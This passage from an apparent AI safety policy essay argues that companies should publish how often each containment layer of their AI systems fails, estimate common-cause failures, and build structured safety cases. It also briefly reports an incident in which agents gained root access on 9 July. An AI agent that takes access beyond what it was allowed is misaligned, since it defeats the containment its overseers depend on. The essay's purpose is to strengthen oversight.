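Even a modest number of reported failures would help. Suppose several evaluators together reported 40 failures of an inner layer, and in six of them the same cause had also defeated the outer layer. The estimated share of inner-layer failures with a common cause would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. That interval is wide, but it would rule out treating the layers as independent. The evaluators would have to include failures from internal tests that harmed nobody, because in most public incidents every layer failed.

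Companies have good reasons to withhold working exploits, unpatched flaws, passwords and exact network layouts. Those reasons don't apply to the number of times each layer failed, or to the general cause of a failure once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI has not said, for example, whether a kernel flaw or a configuration mistake gave its agents root access on 9 July.

Outside reviewers can check material that has to stay private. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and three reviewers worked at its offices for a total of six days. METR (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". A similar statement could accompany a table of layer failures. Anthropic went further in one case and published the Mythos 5 transcript.

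Such data would fit naturally in a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An inventory, a fault tree and the results of conditional tests would be a realistic start, and would let readers see which claims of independence have been tested and which are assumed.
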